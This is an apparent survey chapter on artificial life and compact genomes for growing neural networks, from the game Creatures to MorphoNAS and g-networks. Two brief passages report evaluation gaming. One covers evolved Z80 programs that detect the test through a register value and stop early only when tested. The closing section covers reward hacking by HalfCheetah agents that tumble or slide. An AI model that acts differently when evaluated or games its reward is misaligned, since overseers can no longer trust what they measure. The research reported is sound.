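*Creatures*, a 1996 computer game, relied much less on evolution. Its designers wrote a genome by hand, which grew into an animal that learned. Players raised small furry bipeds called norns, using an on-screen hand to stroke them as a reward or slap them as punishment. Times Higher Education reported sales of 600,000 copies.

The norns in *Creatures* (Grand, Cliff and Malhotra, 1996) have a genome of about 320 genes, stored as a string of bytes. Some genes specify appearance, such as hair type, but most specify a structure, such as a brain region, a chemical reaction or a receptor. None specifies a behavioural trait like fearlessness. Each gene also has a switch-on time. The game rereads the genome at intervals as the norn ages, so some genes take effect only at puberty and others can kill the norn in old age.

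The first norns' brains had about 1,000 neurons in nine regions, called lobes, and about 5,000 connections. All the neurons in a lobe share one set of properties, including a short formula for updating each neuron's state, so the genome doesn't have to describe each neuron separately. The designers encoded the formula so that any mutation still produces one the game can run. Other genes give rules for the initial wiring, and after birth individual connections can detach and search for better inputs.

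A norn turns what it sees into an action in three steps. First, the objects around it compete for its attention, and it looks at the one that wins. Then 640 "concept" neurons respond to combinations of one to four features, each firing only if all its inputs are active. Finally, 16 "decision" neurons, one for each possible action, add up the signals from the concept neurons, and the norn performs the action whose neuron is most active. Because some concept neurons respond to only part of a scene, a norn can apply what it has learned to a new situation. If big things and things with staring eyes have both hurt it before, it will be wary of a big green thing with staring eyes.

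The genome also defines a simple chemistry, in which each chemical is just a number with a concentration. Hunger, pain and other drives are chemicals too, and two kinds of reaction connect them to learning:

drive raiser → drive + punishment

drive reducer + drive → reward

Food releases a hunger reducer, which reacts with a norn's hunger chemical to produce reward. A full norn has no hunger chemical, so eating produces no reward. Norns therefore learn to eat when hungry and not when full, although no gene contains that rule.

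The learning is Hebbian. When a connection carries a signal to a decision neuron that is firing, it becomes sensitive to the reward or punishment chemical. This sensitivity fades gradually, so a consequence that arrives slightly late can still change the right connections. Each connection has a short-term weight that reacts strongly to a single event and a long-term weight that follows slowly. One bad experience therefore discourages a norn at once, but the effect weakens unless the experience is repeated.

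Grand and colleagues reported "occasional examples of apparently emergent 'social' behavior", including cooperation in playing with a ball and chases that looked like the result of unrequited love, but said it was very hard to tell how much was genuine and how much came from the observer's tendency to see human motives. Times Higher Education's *Nine hours to live in Eden* also described pairs of norns bouncing a ball back and forth, but said that a limit of ten norns per machine ruled out large-scale social evolution. Players mostly ran the outer loop by breeding norns and emailing them to each other. Some still run what Rock Paper Shotgun calls "wolfling" worlds, where they leave the norns to live or die on their own.

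### Was there less to it than met the eye?

Bruce Blumberg, who led a group at the MIT Media Lab that built synthetic characters, suspected there was probably "less to Creatures than meets the eye". The remark comes second-hand from *Creatures and Os and Frosh, oh my!*, an essay by a student about to study in that field at the Media Lab. The essay gives some reasons to take this hunch seriously. A norn's brain puts every object into a fixed category such as food, toys or lifting devices, so a player can teach a norn to eat food but can't teach it to eat carrots and leave cake. The dozen or so verbs that norns can learn are also built in.

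The technical description also supports Blumberg. When an object is in view, the program switches on the neuron for that class of object, so norns don't process images. Each decision starts a ready-made script, and the toys and food have their own scripts. Programmers therefore wrote the norn's perceptions and actions, and the norn learned which action suits which situation. The ball games may not need cooperation, because two norns that each enjoy hitting a ball would keep it moving between them even if they ignored each other. Grand and colleagues reported no experiment that could distinguish this from cooperation, and described the project as engineering rather than science.

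Others were more impressed. Dave Cliff, an artificial-life researcher whom the company asked to evaluate the game, judged it one of the most complex artificial-life environments ever created, and joined as a consultant. Joanna Bryson, then at Edinburgh's artificial intelligence department, called norns "the kind of platform everyone talks about having" in a mailing-list message. Bryson (1996) liked that they adapted in three ways, through breeding, a neural network and chemical drives. But Cliff and Bryson were praising the underlying mechanisms, and Blumberg's doubt makes most sense as a doubt about the behaviour. Both judgments seem right, because norns did have genes, chemistry and learning, but used them to choose among a small set of behaviours that people had written.

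### Replicators that nobody wrote

In all these systems, a programmer supplied the means of reproduction, but *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) left it out. The experiment started with a "soup" of 131,072 programs, each made of 64 random bytes, in a language with ten instructions. The system repeatedly joined random pairs of programs end to end, ran the result, cut it in half and returned the halves to the soup. Because code and data shared the same tape, a program could overwrite itself or its partner. There was no fitness score. In 40% of 1,000 runs, programs that copied themselves over their partners took over the soup within 16,000 rounds.

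Whether replicators arise depends heavily on the choice of language. This one has instructions that copy a byte from one place to another, so a short loop is enough for replication. In a variant of Forth, a single byte can copy itself into the partner, and replicators took over within 1,000 rounds in almost every run. SUBLEQ has only one instruction, which subtracts and then may jump. The shortest replicator the team could write in it took 60 bytes, and none ever arose by itself. None arose in a modified SUBLEQ either, where 25 bytes are enough. This fits the counting in the previous section, since any particular string of 25 bytes has only about a one in 10⁶⁰ chance of arising at random.

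Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that replicators arise mainly because programs modify one another, since replicators appeared about as often without random mutations. Two years later, Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), a Google group that included some of the same people, reached a different conclusion in *BFF*. They used a detector that spots a replicator as soon as it appears, before it has spread. The soup produced its first replicator after about 5 million programs on average, compared with 29 million for completely random strings. But random strings in which half the bytes were instructions needed only 450,000, and adding one more useful byte value to that half cut the number to 94,000. Programs have to interact for a replicator to spread, but a well-chosen source of randomness works at least as well for producing one. Choosing that source takes some knowledge of the language,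 so part of the speed came from the experimenters.

In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) studied replicators that do more than copy themselves. They started from random 32-byte programs for the Z80, a real microprocessor, and tested them on arithmetic. A program that correctly computes a given polynomial in the test gets more chances to meet other programs, but it still has to copy itself in those meetings. The first replicators used all 32 bytes for copying, and the number of solved tasks fell as they spread. Later ones used an instruction that copies a whole block of memory. It needs only a few bytes, which left room for the arithmetic. When the experimenters penalised long running times, a few populations evolved programs that stopped early only during the test. These programs distinguished the test from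 a meeting by using a register that is almost always non-zero in the test and always zero in a meeting.

### Why the novelty runs out

In Ray's longest runs of Tierra, programs stayed about 80 instructions long for between 178 million and 1.44 billion executed instructions. Then, within another one or two million executed instructions, programs of about 400 to 800 instructions took over. These communities kept changing in bursts, but Ray never saw their programs move to a substantially different range of sizes. The ability to keep producing interesting new things, as natural evolution has for billions of years, is called open-endedness. Kumar, Lu and colleagues note in *Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models* (2024) that researchers have identified many conditions required for open-endedness but have not yet achieved them.

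One reason is that a simple world poses few problems. The frenetic joggers had solved theirs, and nothing in their world rewarded them for becoming cleverer. They also interbred freely, so one type replaced all the others and the variety that evolution needs was lost. Programs can also run out of space. Cicala and colleagues attribute the ceiling on their programs partly to the 32-byte limit and partly to the programs having no way to cooperate on a task.

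Their experiments also show how a population can stop improving well short of its potential. When a population of 524,288 programs worked on a single polynomial, evolution solved only simple ones, at most 15 of the 32 tasks. Partial credit for near misses didn't help. Evolution solved many more when they divided the same number of programs among all 32 tasks and let 5% of meetings take place between programs assigned to different tasks. Solutions to hard polynomials tended to descend from solutions to particular easier ones, which selection for the hard task alone would not have favoured. With no exchange between tasks, the small populations never solved anything beyond first-degree polynomials, and too much exchange also made results worse.

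Novelty is hard to measure because random noise is always new. In 1998 Bedau, Snyder and Packard proposed measuring how long new components last and comparing the result with that of a "shadow" population in which selection is random. Components that last longer in the real population are probably useful. Adaptive activity measured this way kept growing in the fossil record but levelled off in Echo, an artificial ecosystem. Other researchers measure how far a compression program can shrink a record of the agents' behaviour, or how different each agent is from its nearest neighbours.

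### Evolving agents without a fitness score

Sharma (2026), in *Evolving Self-Organising Agents Without Fitness*, used such measures to ask whether a score is part of the problem. In Sharma's Genesis system, 512 agents live on a grid of simulated chemicals and can move, secrete a chemical or do nothing. Longer genomes require more energy, and the system rejects offspring that require too much, but it doesn't rank the survivors. In seven of twelve runs, useful genetic change continued after Sharma removed the score. In all seven, the compression-based measure of behaviour stopped rising between 140 and 155.

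Evolution in this system had no fitness score, but the designer still built in a good deal of guidance, including a preference for novelty. One component keeps the survival rate between 70% and 90%. Another stores unusual genomes and puts them back when novelty falls too low. Without either of them, more than 90% of runs failed.

The second experiment tested whether agents could exceed the earlier limit on complexity by changing their own environment. Sharma compared ordinary runs with a sham version in which agents still used energy to secrete a chemical, but none of it reached the grid. After 50,000 generations in each of 20 runs, complexity had not grown in either version. This is the most convincing result in the study because the control isolates the effect of the chemical.

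Sharma then replaced the fixed-alphabet genome with a CPPN, a small network that generates the weights of the agent's controller, and protected new designs from early competition. Genome complexity and the number of species rose above the sham runs, but Sharma calls this result preliminary, and it comes from four random seeds and 5,000 generations. In follow-up tests of a later version, which used one seed, the network grew from about 52 nodes to 467 while the environments evolved alongside it, and a version capped at 52 nodes stagnated. Performance held up until Sharma had removed 80% of the large network's connections, and it collapsed at 90%. Sharma interprets this as evidence that the whole network contributes to performance, but it could equally mean that most of the connections were unnecessary.

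### Searching for worlds with a vision model

Kumar and colleagues automated an earlier stage, the choice of the world itself. Their method, ASAL, uses CLIP, a neural network trained on captioned images that turns pictures and text into lists of numbers, so that a picture and a fitting caption get similar lists. The researcher supplies a family of simulations with adjustable settings. ASAL can then search for settings whose pictures match a written description, for a varied collection of worlds, or for a single world that keeps changing. For the last of these it minimises

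average over *T* of max ⟨*v*(*T*), *v*(*T*′)⟩, for all *T*′ earlier than *T*.

Here *v*(*T*) is the list of numbers CLIP produces for the picture at time *T*, and the brackets measure how similar two lists are. A world scores well if each picture differs from even the most similar earlier picture.

The search found new flocking patterns in a version of boids where a small neural network replaces Reynolds's three rules. It also found unfamiliar cell-like forms in Lenia, a continuous version of the Game of Life, and cellular automata that, like the Game of Life, keep changing. *Guiding Evolution of Artificial Life Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes a successor, *ASAL++*, in which a second model proposes new targets as the search goes on, so the people running it no longer have to think of every target.

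The score uses CLIP to measure visual novelty over a limited number of steps, and CLIP learned which features of a picture matter from images and captions that people had put online. A world could score well if its appearance changed, even if its inhabitants learned nothing. Kumar and colleagues chose CLIP to stand in for a human observer because they regard open-endedness as partly subjective, and they acknowledge that some researchers think it can't be quantified at all.

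## How does a small program build a neural network?

The genomes in PolyWorld and *Creatures* described groups of neurons and left most individual connections to chance and learning. Other researchers wanted a small genome to determine every connection, and usually its weight, without listing them. They have tried formulas, rewriting rules, and simulated cells that divide and connect. These methods differ mainly in how much growth they involve, with formulas involving none.

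### A formula for every connection

In an embryo, chemicals spread out and form gradients, and a cell's place in those gradients helps determine what it becomes. In *Exploiting Regularity Without Development*, Stanley proposed leaving out the chemistry and describing the finished pattern directly by combining functions that resemble gradients. The result, a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN), is a small network whose nodes compute functions such as sines, straight lines and Gaussians (bell curves). It takes the coordinates of a point and returns a value for that point, such as a colour. Gaussians are symmetrical and sines repeat, so combining them easily produces symmetry, repetition, and repetition with variation.

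HyperNEAT, which Stanley, David D'Ambrosio and Jason Gauci published in 2009, uses a CPPN to wire a neural network. The experimenter first gives every neuron a position on a plane. For each pair of neurons, the CPPN takes both sets of coordinates and returns the weight of the connection from one to the other:

*w* = CPPN(*x*₁, *y*₁, *x*₂, *y*₂).

If the result is close to zero, the decoder leaves that connection out. This is an indirect encoding but not a developmental one, because no weight depends on any other.

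The outer loop evolves the CPPN with an older method called NEAT. NEAT starts with very simple CPPNs, then mutates them by changing their weights or adding nodes and links. A CPPN's fitness is the score of the network it wires.

A CPPN consisting of a single Gaussian, *w* = exp(−(*x*₁ − *x*₂)²), can produce symmetric wiring. With three sensor neurons at *x* = −1, 0 and 1, and three motor neurons at the same positions, each sensor has a connection of weight 1 to the motor neuron at its own position and 0.37 to that neuron's neighbours. The weight from one end to the other is only 0.02, so the decoder drops it. Swapping left and right changes the sign of *x*₁ − *x*₂, but squaring removes the sign, so the two halves of the wiring are mirror images. The genome contains no rule about left and right, and the same formula would wire three thousand sensors just as symmetrically.

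A single mutation can break the symmetry by adding 0.3*x*₁ to the formula. The weights straight across then become 0.7 on the left, 1 in the middle and 1.3 on the right. The wiring pattern still repeats, but it now changes gradually from one side to the other.

HyperNEAT's decoder includes a good deal of human knowledge because the experimenter chooses the layout of the neurons. If the experimenter placed related sensors at random, their positions would not help determine which neurons should connect. A later version, evolvable-substrate HyperNEAT, also determines where to put the neurons.

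### Rewriting a table of connections

In *Designing Neural Networks Using Genetic Algorithms with Graph Generation System* (1990), Kitano produced a network's wiring in steps, using rules derived from L-systems. The phenotype is a table with a 1 in row *i* and column *j* if neuron *i* connects to neuron *j*, and a 0 otherwise. Each rule replaces one symbol with a 2 × 2 block of symbols, so every step doubles the table's width and height.

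Here is a small set of rules of this kind, in which F stands for a block of four 1s and Z for a block of four 0s:

```
S →  A B      A →  Z F      B →  Z Z      C →  Z Z
     C A           Z Z           F Z           Z Z
```

Starting from S, the first step gives the block A B / C A. The next step replaces each of those letters:

```
Z F Z Z
Z Z F Z
Z Z Z F
Z Z Z Z
```

Writing out each F and Z gives a table of 64 digits for eight neurons. The neurons form four layers of two, and each layer connects fully to the next. The rule for A wires both halves of the network, and the rule for B joins them.

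The four rules contain 16 symbols. There are six different symbols, so each takes three bits, and the genome is 48 bits long while the table is 64. This saving is small, but it grows quickly with the size of the network. Three more rules continue the same layered pattern to 16 neurons. The genome then has 28 symbols of four bits each, or 112 bits, while the table has 256. Each further doubling of the number of neurons adds only three rules but makes the table four times as big.

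Kitano assigned a fixed symbol to each of the 16 possible blocks of 0s and 1s and evolved the remaining rules (summarised in Shemer, 1998, *Artificial life Seminar 1998*). He tested the method on an encoder problem, in which a network has to pass four or eight different signals through a middle layer and reproduce them on the other side. Evolving the rules produced good networks much faster than evolving the full table, although later researchers disputed the reason.

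The genome in this system specifies only which connections exist. Training sets their weights, starting from random values, so the same genome can score well in one test and badly in the next. Yao (1999), in *Evolving Artificial Neural Networks*, warned that this noise can mislead evolution. Training each network many times and averaging the scores reduces the noise but takes far more computing, which Yao gave as a major reason early studies evolved only small networks. Yao also noted that the rules can't be recursive, that someone often has to fix the number of steps in advance, and that the method is poor at finding detailed patterns among individual neurons.

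### A program in every cell

Frédéric Gruau's cellular encoding allows recursion and grows the network from a single cell. *A Neural compiler*, by Gruau, Ratajszczak and Wiber, describes the genome as a tree of instructions. Every cell has a copy of the whole tree and a pointer to one place in it. When a cell's turn comes, it carries out the instruction at its pointer, and the pointer moves down the tree.

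Two of the instructions divide a cell. SEQ puts the two new cells in a row. One keeps the parent's incoming connections, the other keeps the outgoing ones, and a new connection of weight 1 joins them. PAR puts the new cells side by side, and both keep all the parent's connections. After either division, one cell follows the left branch of the tree and the other follows the right. END turns a cell into a finished neuron.

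The following program has 11 instructions:

SEQ( PAR( END, END ), SEQ( PAR( INCBIAS( END ), END ), VAL−( END ) ) )

The program grows a network for "exclusive or" (XOR), which should output 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Each neuron fires (outputs 1) if the weighted sum of its inputs is above its threshold, which starts at 0. The outermost SEQ splits the starting cell into an upper and a lower cell. The upper cell splits side by side into the two inputs. The lower cell splits into a middle cell and an output cell, and the middle cell then splits side by side, so both middle neurons receive both inputs. INCBIAS raises the threshold of one middle neuron to 1, so it fires only if both inputs are 1, while the other fires if either is. VAL− makes the weight from the neuron with the raised threshold to the output neuron negative. The output neuron therefore fires when one input is 1 but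 not when both are.

The order in which cells act matters, because if the output cell carried out VAL− before the middle cell divided, the division would copy the negative weight and the network would fail. Cellular encoding therefore keeps the cells in a queue, so that no cell acts twice while another is still waiting.

Another instruction, REC, sends a cell's pointer back to the top of the tree, up to a set number of times. If REC replaces the END of one input, with an END beneath it for the final pass, that input grows into a second XOR network, one of whose inputs can grow into a third, and so on. The whole network calculates whether an odd number of its inputs are 1. Changing only the number of passes through the tree, from two to a hundred, increases the number of inputs from three to 101.

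Gruau (1994) argued that neural networks needed this kind of modularity, and used evolution to search for the programs. But Gruau and colleagues also built a compiler that turns an ordinary Pascal program into cellular code, which grows a network that does what the program specifies. Such a network's behaviour is directly programmed, even though the network grew from a single cell.

### Genes that switch each other on and off

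In Gruau's system, a cell's place in the tree determines what it does. In animals, what a cell does depends heavily on the chemicals around it. Jakobi applied this idea to robot controllers in *Harnessing Morphogenesis*. A single cell divides and moves as proteins interact with an artificial genome, and the resulting cells then grow connections guided by chemicals.

Bongard and Pfeifer, in *Evolving Complete Agents using Artificial Ontogeny*, grew a body and its neural network together. Each genome begins as a string of 100 random numbers between 0 and 1. Any number below 0.1 can mark the start of a gene, which gives about ten genes. The next seven numbers specify which chemical controls the gene, at what concentrations, and whether it switches the gene on or off. They also specify which chemical the gene releases, how much, and from which part of the body unit. In one example, a gene releases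 chemical 22 unless the concentration of chemical 3 is between 0.5 and 0.99, and another gene releases chemical 3 in response to chemical 22.

The body starts as one sphere with a small dose of a chemical on one side. As the chemical spreads, it forms a gradient that can give the body a main axis, much as a chemical from the mother does in a fruit fly's egg. Of the 24 chemicals, one makes a sphere grow, another stops its growth, 17 change the neurons and five affect only genes. When a sphere's radius has doubled, it splits, and the new sphere attaches where the growth chemical is most concentrated. The changes to neurons use operations adapted from Gruau's, such as splitting a neuron, moving it or strengthening a connection. Growth stops after 300 steps, and the agent then has to travel towards a target or push a large block.

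Evolution produced agents that could travel and agents that could push blocks, but the designers supplied much of the travellers' wiring. Each new sphere came with a touch sensor already connected to a motor neuron, and in most runs evolution succeeded by changing the body and changed these circuits little or not at all. The block pushers give better evidence that the wiring also developed. They grew to the maximum of 50 spheres, and several of the middle spheres lost their motor neurons during growth but kept their sensors.

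Bongard and Pfeifer also compared successive record holders from the same population. Mutations that took effect early in growth changed the agent by widely varying amounts, while later ones usually made smaller changes. The comparison left out harmful mutations, so it doesn't show how risky the early ones were.

People can write such chemical rules by hand too. *An instruction language for self-construction in the context of neural networks* defines 11 basic instructions, including ones for moving, dividing, releasing a chemical and detecting one. A program can guide a growing nerve fibre across the midline of the brain, for example, with two rules. The first makes the fibre follow a chemical whose concentration peaks near the midline. Once the concentration passes a threshold, the second makes the fibre avoid that chemical, so it grows away on the other side. Similar rules make one simulated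 cell multiply and specialise, reproducing important features of the growing cortex.

### Training the growth rule

*Growing Neural Cellular Automata* (2020), by Alexander Mordvintsev and three colleagues, replaced hand-written chemistry with a rule found by training. Its cells sit on a grid, and each one holds 16 numbers. Four of these give the cell's colour and opacity, and the other 12 have no fixed meaning. At each step, the program measures how the 16 numbers vary across a cell and its eight neighbours. A small neural network, identical in every cell, uses these measurements and the cell's own numbers to calculate how those numbers should change. About half the cells, picked at random, then change, so they don't all update at once. Finally, the program sets all 16 numbers to zero in any cell that is nearly transparent and has only nearly transparent neighbours.

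Training starts with a single cell, runs the rule for 64 to 96 steps and compares the grid with a target picture, such as a lizard. It then adjusts the shared network to reduce the difference. The earliest rules could draw the lizard, but many of the drawings decayed or kept growing if the simulation continued. The researchers fixed this by training on grids left over from previous runs. When they also erased patches of those grids during training, the cells learned to regrow the missing parts. Some rules could regrow parts of the picture even without this training.

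The target picture specified every pixel of the lizard, but nobody specified how the cells should cooperate to draw and repair it. The rule was not compact, since it had about 8,000 weights and the picture contained only 6,400 numbers (40 by 40 cells, with four values each).

Pictures can become networks if the decoder reads the grown pattern as a table of weights, as a method called HyperNCA did in 2022. Najarro, Sudhakaran and Risi (2023), in *Towards Self-Assembling Artificial Neural Networks through Neural Developmental Programs*, applied the rule to the growing network itself. In the evolved version of their neural developmental program, each neuron has a state, which is a short list of numbers, and growth usually begins with one neuron. Each cycle of growth has three stages:

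1. Neurons exchange information with the neurons they are connected to, and a small shared network updates their states.
2. A second shared network decides from each neuron's state whether to add a new neuron beside it. The new neuron connects to its parent and the parent's neighbours.
3. A third shared network sets the weight of each connection from the states of the two neurons it joins.

The genome consists of the weights of these three small networks, so it stays the same size however large the network it grows. A genome of 162 numbers grew a network of 10 neurons and 33 connections that earned the maximum 500 points, one per time step, on CartPole, a standard test of balancing a pole on a cart by pushing the cart left or right. On Lunar Lander, a simulated landing on uneven ground, a genome of 868 numbers grew a network with 78 connections. It averaged 116 points, below the 200 required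 to solve the task.

These genomes were several times larger than the tables of weights they produced. Najarro and colleagues pointed out that with longer growth the tables would eventually become larger than the genomes, but they found that growing more neurons than a task needs can worsen performance. In a second version, which used gradient-based training instead of evolution, the Lunar Lander score peaked at 130 with 37 neurons and fell to 110 with 77.

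### Why the neurons had to be kept different

If all neurons follow the same deterministic rule, any two with the same state and surroundings will behave identically from then on. Nisioti, Plantec and colleagues (2024) found in *Growing Artificial Neural Networks for Control* that the neurons in neural developmental programs tended to converge to the same state soon after starting in different ones. The neurons then all behaved alike, and the weights either grew enormous or shrank almost to zero. Training could in principle have produced a rule that kept the neurons different, but it rarely did.

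Nisioti and colleagues tried two ways to keep neurons different from one another. One was to start with several cells, one for each input and output, and give each a permanent label that its descendants inherit. The other was lateral inhibition, borrowed from real embryos, in which a cell that has just changed stops its neighbours from making the same kind of change for two steps. In a test without the labels, the differences between neurons vanished within the first few steps of growth unless the cells used lateral inhibition.

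With the labels, the method grew networks of up to 100 neurons that solved four simulated movement tasks, including making a two-legged "cheetah" and a four-legged "ant" run, but without them it made no progress on any task. These results are averages of only three training runs per method. A simpler program, which computed all the weights from the labels in one step, performed about as well, so the experiments didn't show that growth itself helped.

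Every decoder that grows a network from identical cells needs a way to make them differ. Bongard and Pfeifer put the initial chemical on one side of the sphere, Mordvintsev and colleagues updated cells at random, and Gruau sent the two halves of a dividing cell down different branches. In most of these cases the designer supplied the first difference, and the rules produced many more from it.

### MorphoNAS, from one cell to a controller

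MorphoNAS combines most of these ideas in one small system. Glybovets and Medvid (2025), in *MorphoNAS*, grow a network on a grid whose opposite edges join, starting from one progenitor, a cell that can divide or turn into a neuron. There are usually three chemicals, all initially absent. At each step:

1. Every cell releases the chemicals, at rates that differ between progenitors and neurons.
2. The chemicals spread to neighbouring squares.
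3. The chemicals suppress one another. The program multiplies the concentration *c*ₘ of each chemical by (1 − α*c*ₙ) for every other chemical *n*, where α is the strength of the suppression.
4. A progenitor divides into a neighbouring square if the chemical signal for division is above a threshold. If it isn't, but the signal for specialising is above another threshold, the progenitor becomes a neuron.
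5. Each neuron extends an axon, its outgoing fibre, towards higher concentrations. If the axon reaches another neuron where the concentration is high enough, it forms a connection.

The initial weight of the connection is

*w* = max(0.01, *c* / (1 + *d*)),

where *c* is the concentration at the target neuron and *d* is the distance to it. A concentration of 0.8 gives a weight of 0.4 at distance 1 and 0.2 at distance 3. Weights can't be negative, so no neuron can directly inhibit another.

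Growth is deterministic once the genome is fixed, so differences between cells must come from the genome and the order of growth. Glybovets and Medvid print one genome in full. At each step, it sends 35% of one chemical to one neighbouring square and none to the square beside that one. This uneven spreading makes the chemicals drift, which gives the tissue a direction. The genome grew 31 neurons and 87 connections in 215 steps.

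The outer loop had found it by searching for a network with those totals and two neurons without inputs. Glybovets and Medvid set 20 such targets, taken from random networks with 8 to 31 neurons, and evolution met each target in at least some runs. The success rate fell to 25% for the target with 30 neurons and 232 connections. These tests show that evolution can control the size and density of a grown network, but matching the totals is much easier than reproducing a particular pattern of connections.

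### What 50,000 random genomes show

Medvid, Valenia and Glybovets (2026), in *Activity-Dependent Plasticity in Morphogenetically-Grown Recurrent Networks*, mainly studied the effects of learning in grown networks. To get these networks, they drew 50,000 random MorphoNAS genomes, each with 54 parameters, and tested the network grown from each on CartPole without learning or selection. For each of the 2,362 grown networks that scored at least 200, they also made five random networks with the same numbers of neurons and connections.

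| Mean score out of 500 | Grown from random genomes | Matched random networks |
|---|---|---|
| Below 200 (weak) | 47,638 (95.3%) | 11,745 (99.4%) |
| 200 to 350 | 1,235 | 17 |
| 350 to 450 | 256 | 18 |
| 450 to 475 | 102 | 4 |
| 475 or more (perfect) | 769 (1.5%) | 26 (0.2%) |

Nobody had selected these genomes for anything, so the 769 perfect controllers are due to the decoder, the ease of the task and luck. One genome in 65 (about 2⁻⁶) is perfect, so finding one that balances the pole takes only about six bits of selection, even though the genome has 54 parameters. Among the matched random networks, one in 454 is perfect, which corresponds to about nine bits. By this measure, the MorphoNAS decoder contributes about three bits of knowledge about pole balancing.

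That advantage is real but small, and the wiring may not explain all of it. In grown networks the weights depend on chemicals and distance, while the random networks' weights were drawn uniformly between 0.01 and 1. Medvid and colleagues acknowledge that this difference could account for some of the gap. Only 65 random networks scored at least 200, so the figures for those networks are rough.

The ease of the task matters more. Glybovets and Medvid cite a study by Oller and colleagues in which over 3% of networks with random weights managed CartPole. Those networks had no growth process, though the percentages aren't strictly comparable because the set-ups differ. In Glybovets and Medvid's own experiment, 94 of 100 runs had a perfect controller among the first 500 random genomes, before any evolution. Most of the winning networks filled the 10 × 10 grid with 100 neurons. With a penalty on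 larger networks, 39% of runs ended with only six neurons, which were the four inputs and two outputs that CartPole needs.

Medvid and colleagues also tried Acrobot, a harder task in which the controller has to swing up a two-jointed arm. Of 5,000 random genomes, 87 solved it, again about one in 60. Neither task is hard enough to show how much behaviour a growth program can specify.

### How large have grown networks become?

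The networks are still small. Bongard and Pfeifer allowed at most 100 neurons, Nisioti and colleagues grew networks of up to 100, and the largest network in the 2025 MorphoNAS experiments also had 100. In 2026, Medvid and colleagues used a grid with room for 400 cells on the Acrobot task, and Stuy and Weddington's foraging creatures, wired by rewriting rules, had 256 neurons. For comparison, the roundworm C. elegans has 302. Najarro and colleagues reached 93% accuracy at recognising 8 × 8 images of handwritten digits with a network of 98 neurons, but the program that grew it had 13,739 parameters.

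Formulas have produced much larger networks than growth has. Researchers have used HyperNEAT for networks with millions of connections. Shuvaev and colleagues' g-network, a small network that computes connection strengths from neurons' tags, also skips growth. Making the network bigger doesn't add steps where a formula can go wrong, whereas an early error in a growing network can affect everything that follows, as it did when the neurons became identical. With growth, the outer loop also has to grow every candidate network before testing it.

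## How much working behaviour fits in a small genome?

A formula can wire a very large network, but most large networks can't do anything useful. Innate performance, which is how well an agent does a task before any learning in its lifetime, is therefore a better measure of what a genome specifies than network size. Shuvaev and colleagues looked for the smallest genome that could produce a network that works untrained. A genome of 1,973 numbers produced a network of 636,010 weights and thresholds that recognised 94% of handwritten digits. However, in their method a full-sized network learns the task first and the researchers then fit the genome to it, so the result is weaker evidence about evolution than it may seem.

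### Two labels in, one weight out

The genome in these experiments is the g-network. For the digits, the large network has 784 inputs (one for each pixel of a 28 × 28 image), 800 middle neurons and 10 outputs. Every neuron's tags form a ten-bit label. A pixel's label gives its column in five bits and its row in another five, while a middle neuron's label is just its number in binary. To find the weight from the pixel in column 3, row 4 to middle neuron 6, the g-network takes the two labels

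00010 00110 and 0000000110

and returns a single number, say 0.12. Running it on all 627,200 pairs of pixels and middle neurons fills in the first layer of connections. A second g-network does the same for the connections to the outputs, and a third sets the middle neurons' thresholds.

The pixel labels use a Gray code, where consecutive numbers differ by only one bit. In ordinary binary, 3 and 4 are 011 and 100, which differ in every position, but in Gray code they are 010 and 110. Neighbouring pixels therefore have similar labels. Shuvaev and colleagues explained in an early version of the work that this makes it easier to find wiring rules that exploit the layout of the image. The designers supplied this information about which pixels are neighbours, and the 1,973 numbers don't include it.

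The aim is to minimise

*J* = *E*₀(*G*) + γ*H*(*G*),

where *E*₀(*G*) is the error of the untrained network that genome *G* produces, *H*(*G*) is the amount of information in the genome, and γ sets how much a larger genome must reduce the error to be worth its size. In practice, Shuvaev and colleagues chose a size for the g-network and then minimised only the error. They repeated three steps:

1. Train the large network on the task for a while, adjusting all its weights.
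2. Train the g-networks to reproduce those weights from the neurons' labels.
3. Replace the large network's weights with the g-networks' approximations, and return to step 1.

After 500 rounds, they built a fresh network from the g-networks alone and tested it on images they had kept out of training. Untrained g-networks gave a nine-layer network such poor weights that it couldn't learn at all, so it kept most of its own trained weights in the early rounds, and the g-networks' share grew gradually.

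### What the untrained networks could do

Besides the digits, Shuvaev and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten categories such as cats and aeroplanes. Random guessing gives 10% accuracy on either task.

| Task | Genome (parameters) | Compression | Correct before training | Correct when fully trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 1,973 | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Digits | 613 | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
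| CIFAR-10 | 14,958 | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,798 | 361-fold | 56% | 89% |

Shuvaev and colleagues tested whether the g-networks had learned more than the range of weights a good network has. They shuffled the digit network's weights, keeping the same values but putting them in different places. Accuracy fell to 10%, so the arrangement was essential. The shuffled network still learned much faster than one with ordinary random weights, so a suitable range of values helps learning even without the right wiring.

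Shuvaev and colleagues had hoped that compressing a network into a small genome would keep its most general features and discard the rest. Their first test did not support this. A network grown from the digit genome learned to classify pictures of clothing slightly more slowly than a network with random weights, as if it first had to unlearn the digits. They suspected that both tasks were too simple to require features that would be useful elsewhere.

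The results were better with photographs. A genome fitted to CIFAR-10 helped a network learn to read house numbers in street photographs, cutting the training from about 20 passes through the data to one. Copying all the weights of a trained CIFAR-10 network worked equally well, but required transferring 92 times as many numbers. When only the first layer was transferred, the compressed version did better than the copied weights, reaching 50% accuracy after 3.2 passes instead of 4.8. Transferring only the last two layers made learning slower than starting from random weights. Apparently the early layers contain features that suit many kinds of picture, while the last ones are specific to the original categories.

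Compression didn't make learning on the original task faster. The genome gave the compressed CIFAR-10 networks a higher starting score, but they then improved along the same curve as a network that had started from random weights and already reached that score.

### Video games and a running cheetah

The method also worked for agents that learn from reward. In the Atari game BeamRider, where the player shoots enemy ships and dodges debris, the full network had about 3.3 million parameters. A network grown from a genome 492 times smaller played almost as well from its first game, and performance remained excellent up to about 3,500-fold compression. Results were similar for Space Invaders.

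HalfCheetah is a simulated two-legged runner that earns reward for speed and loses some for using force. Ordinary training sometimes produced normal running, but more often produced cheetahs that tumbled on their heads or slid along on their backs. These gaits often earned about as much reward as running. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means scoring well in a way the designer didn't intend. With 4.9-fold compression, Shuvaev and colleagues saw only conventional running, and the cheetah ran at almost full speed from its first attempt.

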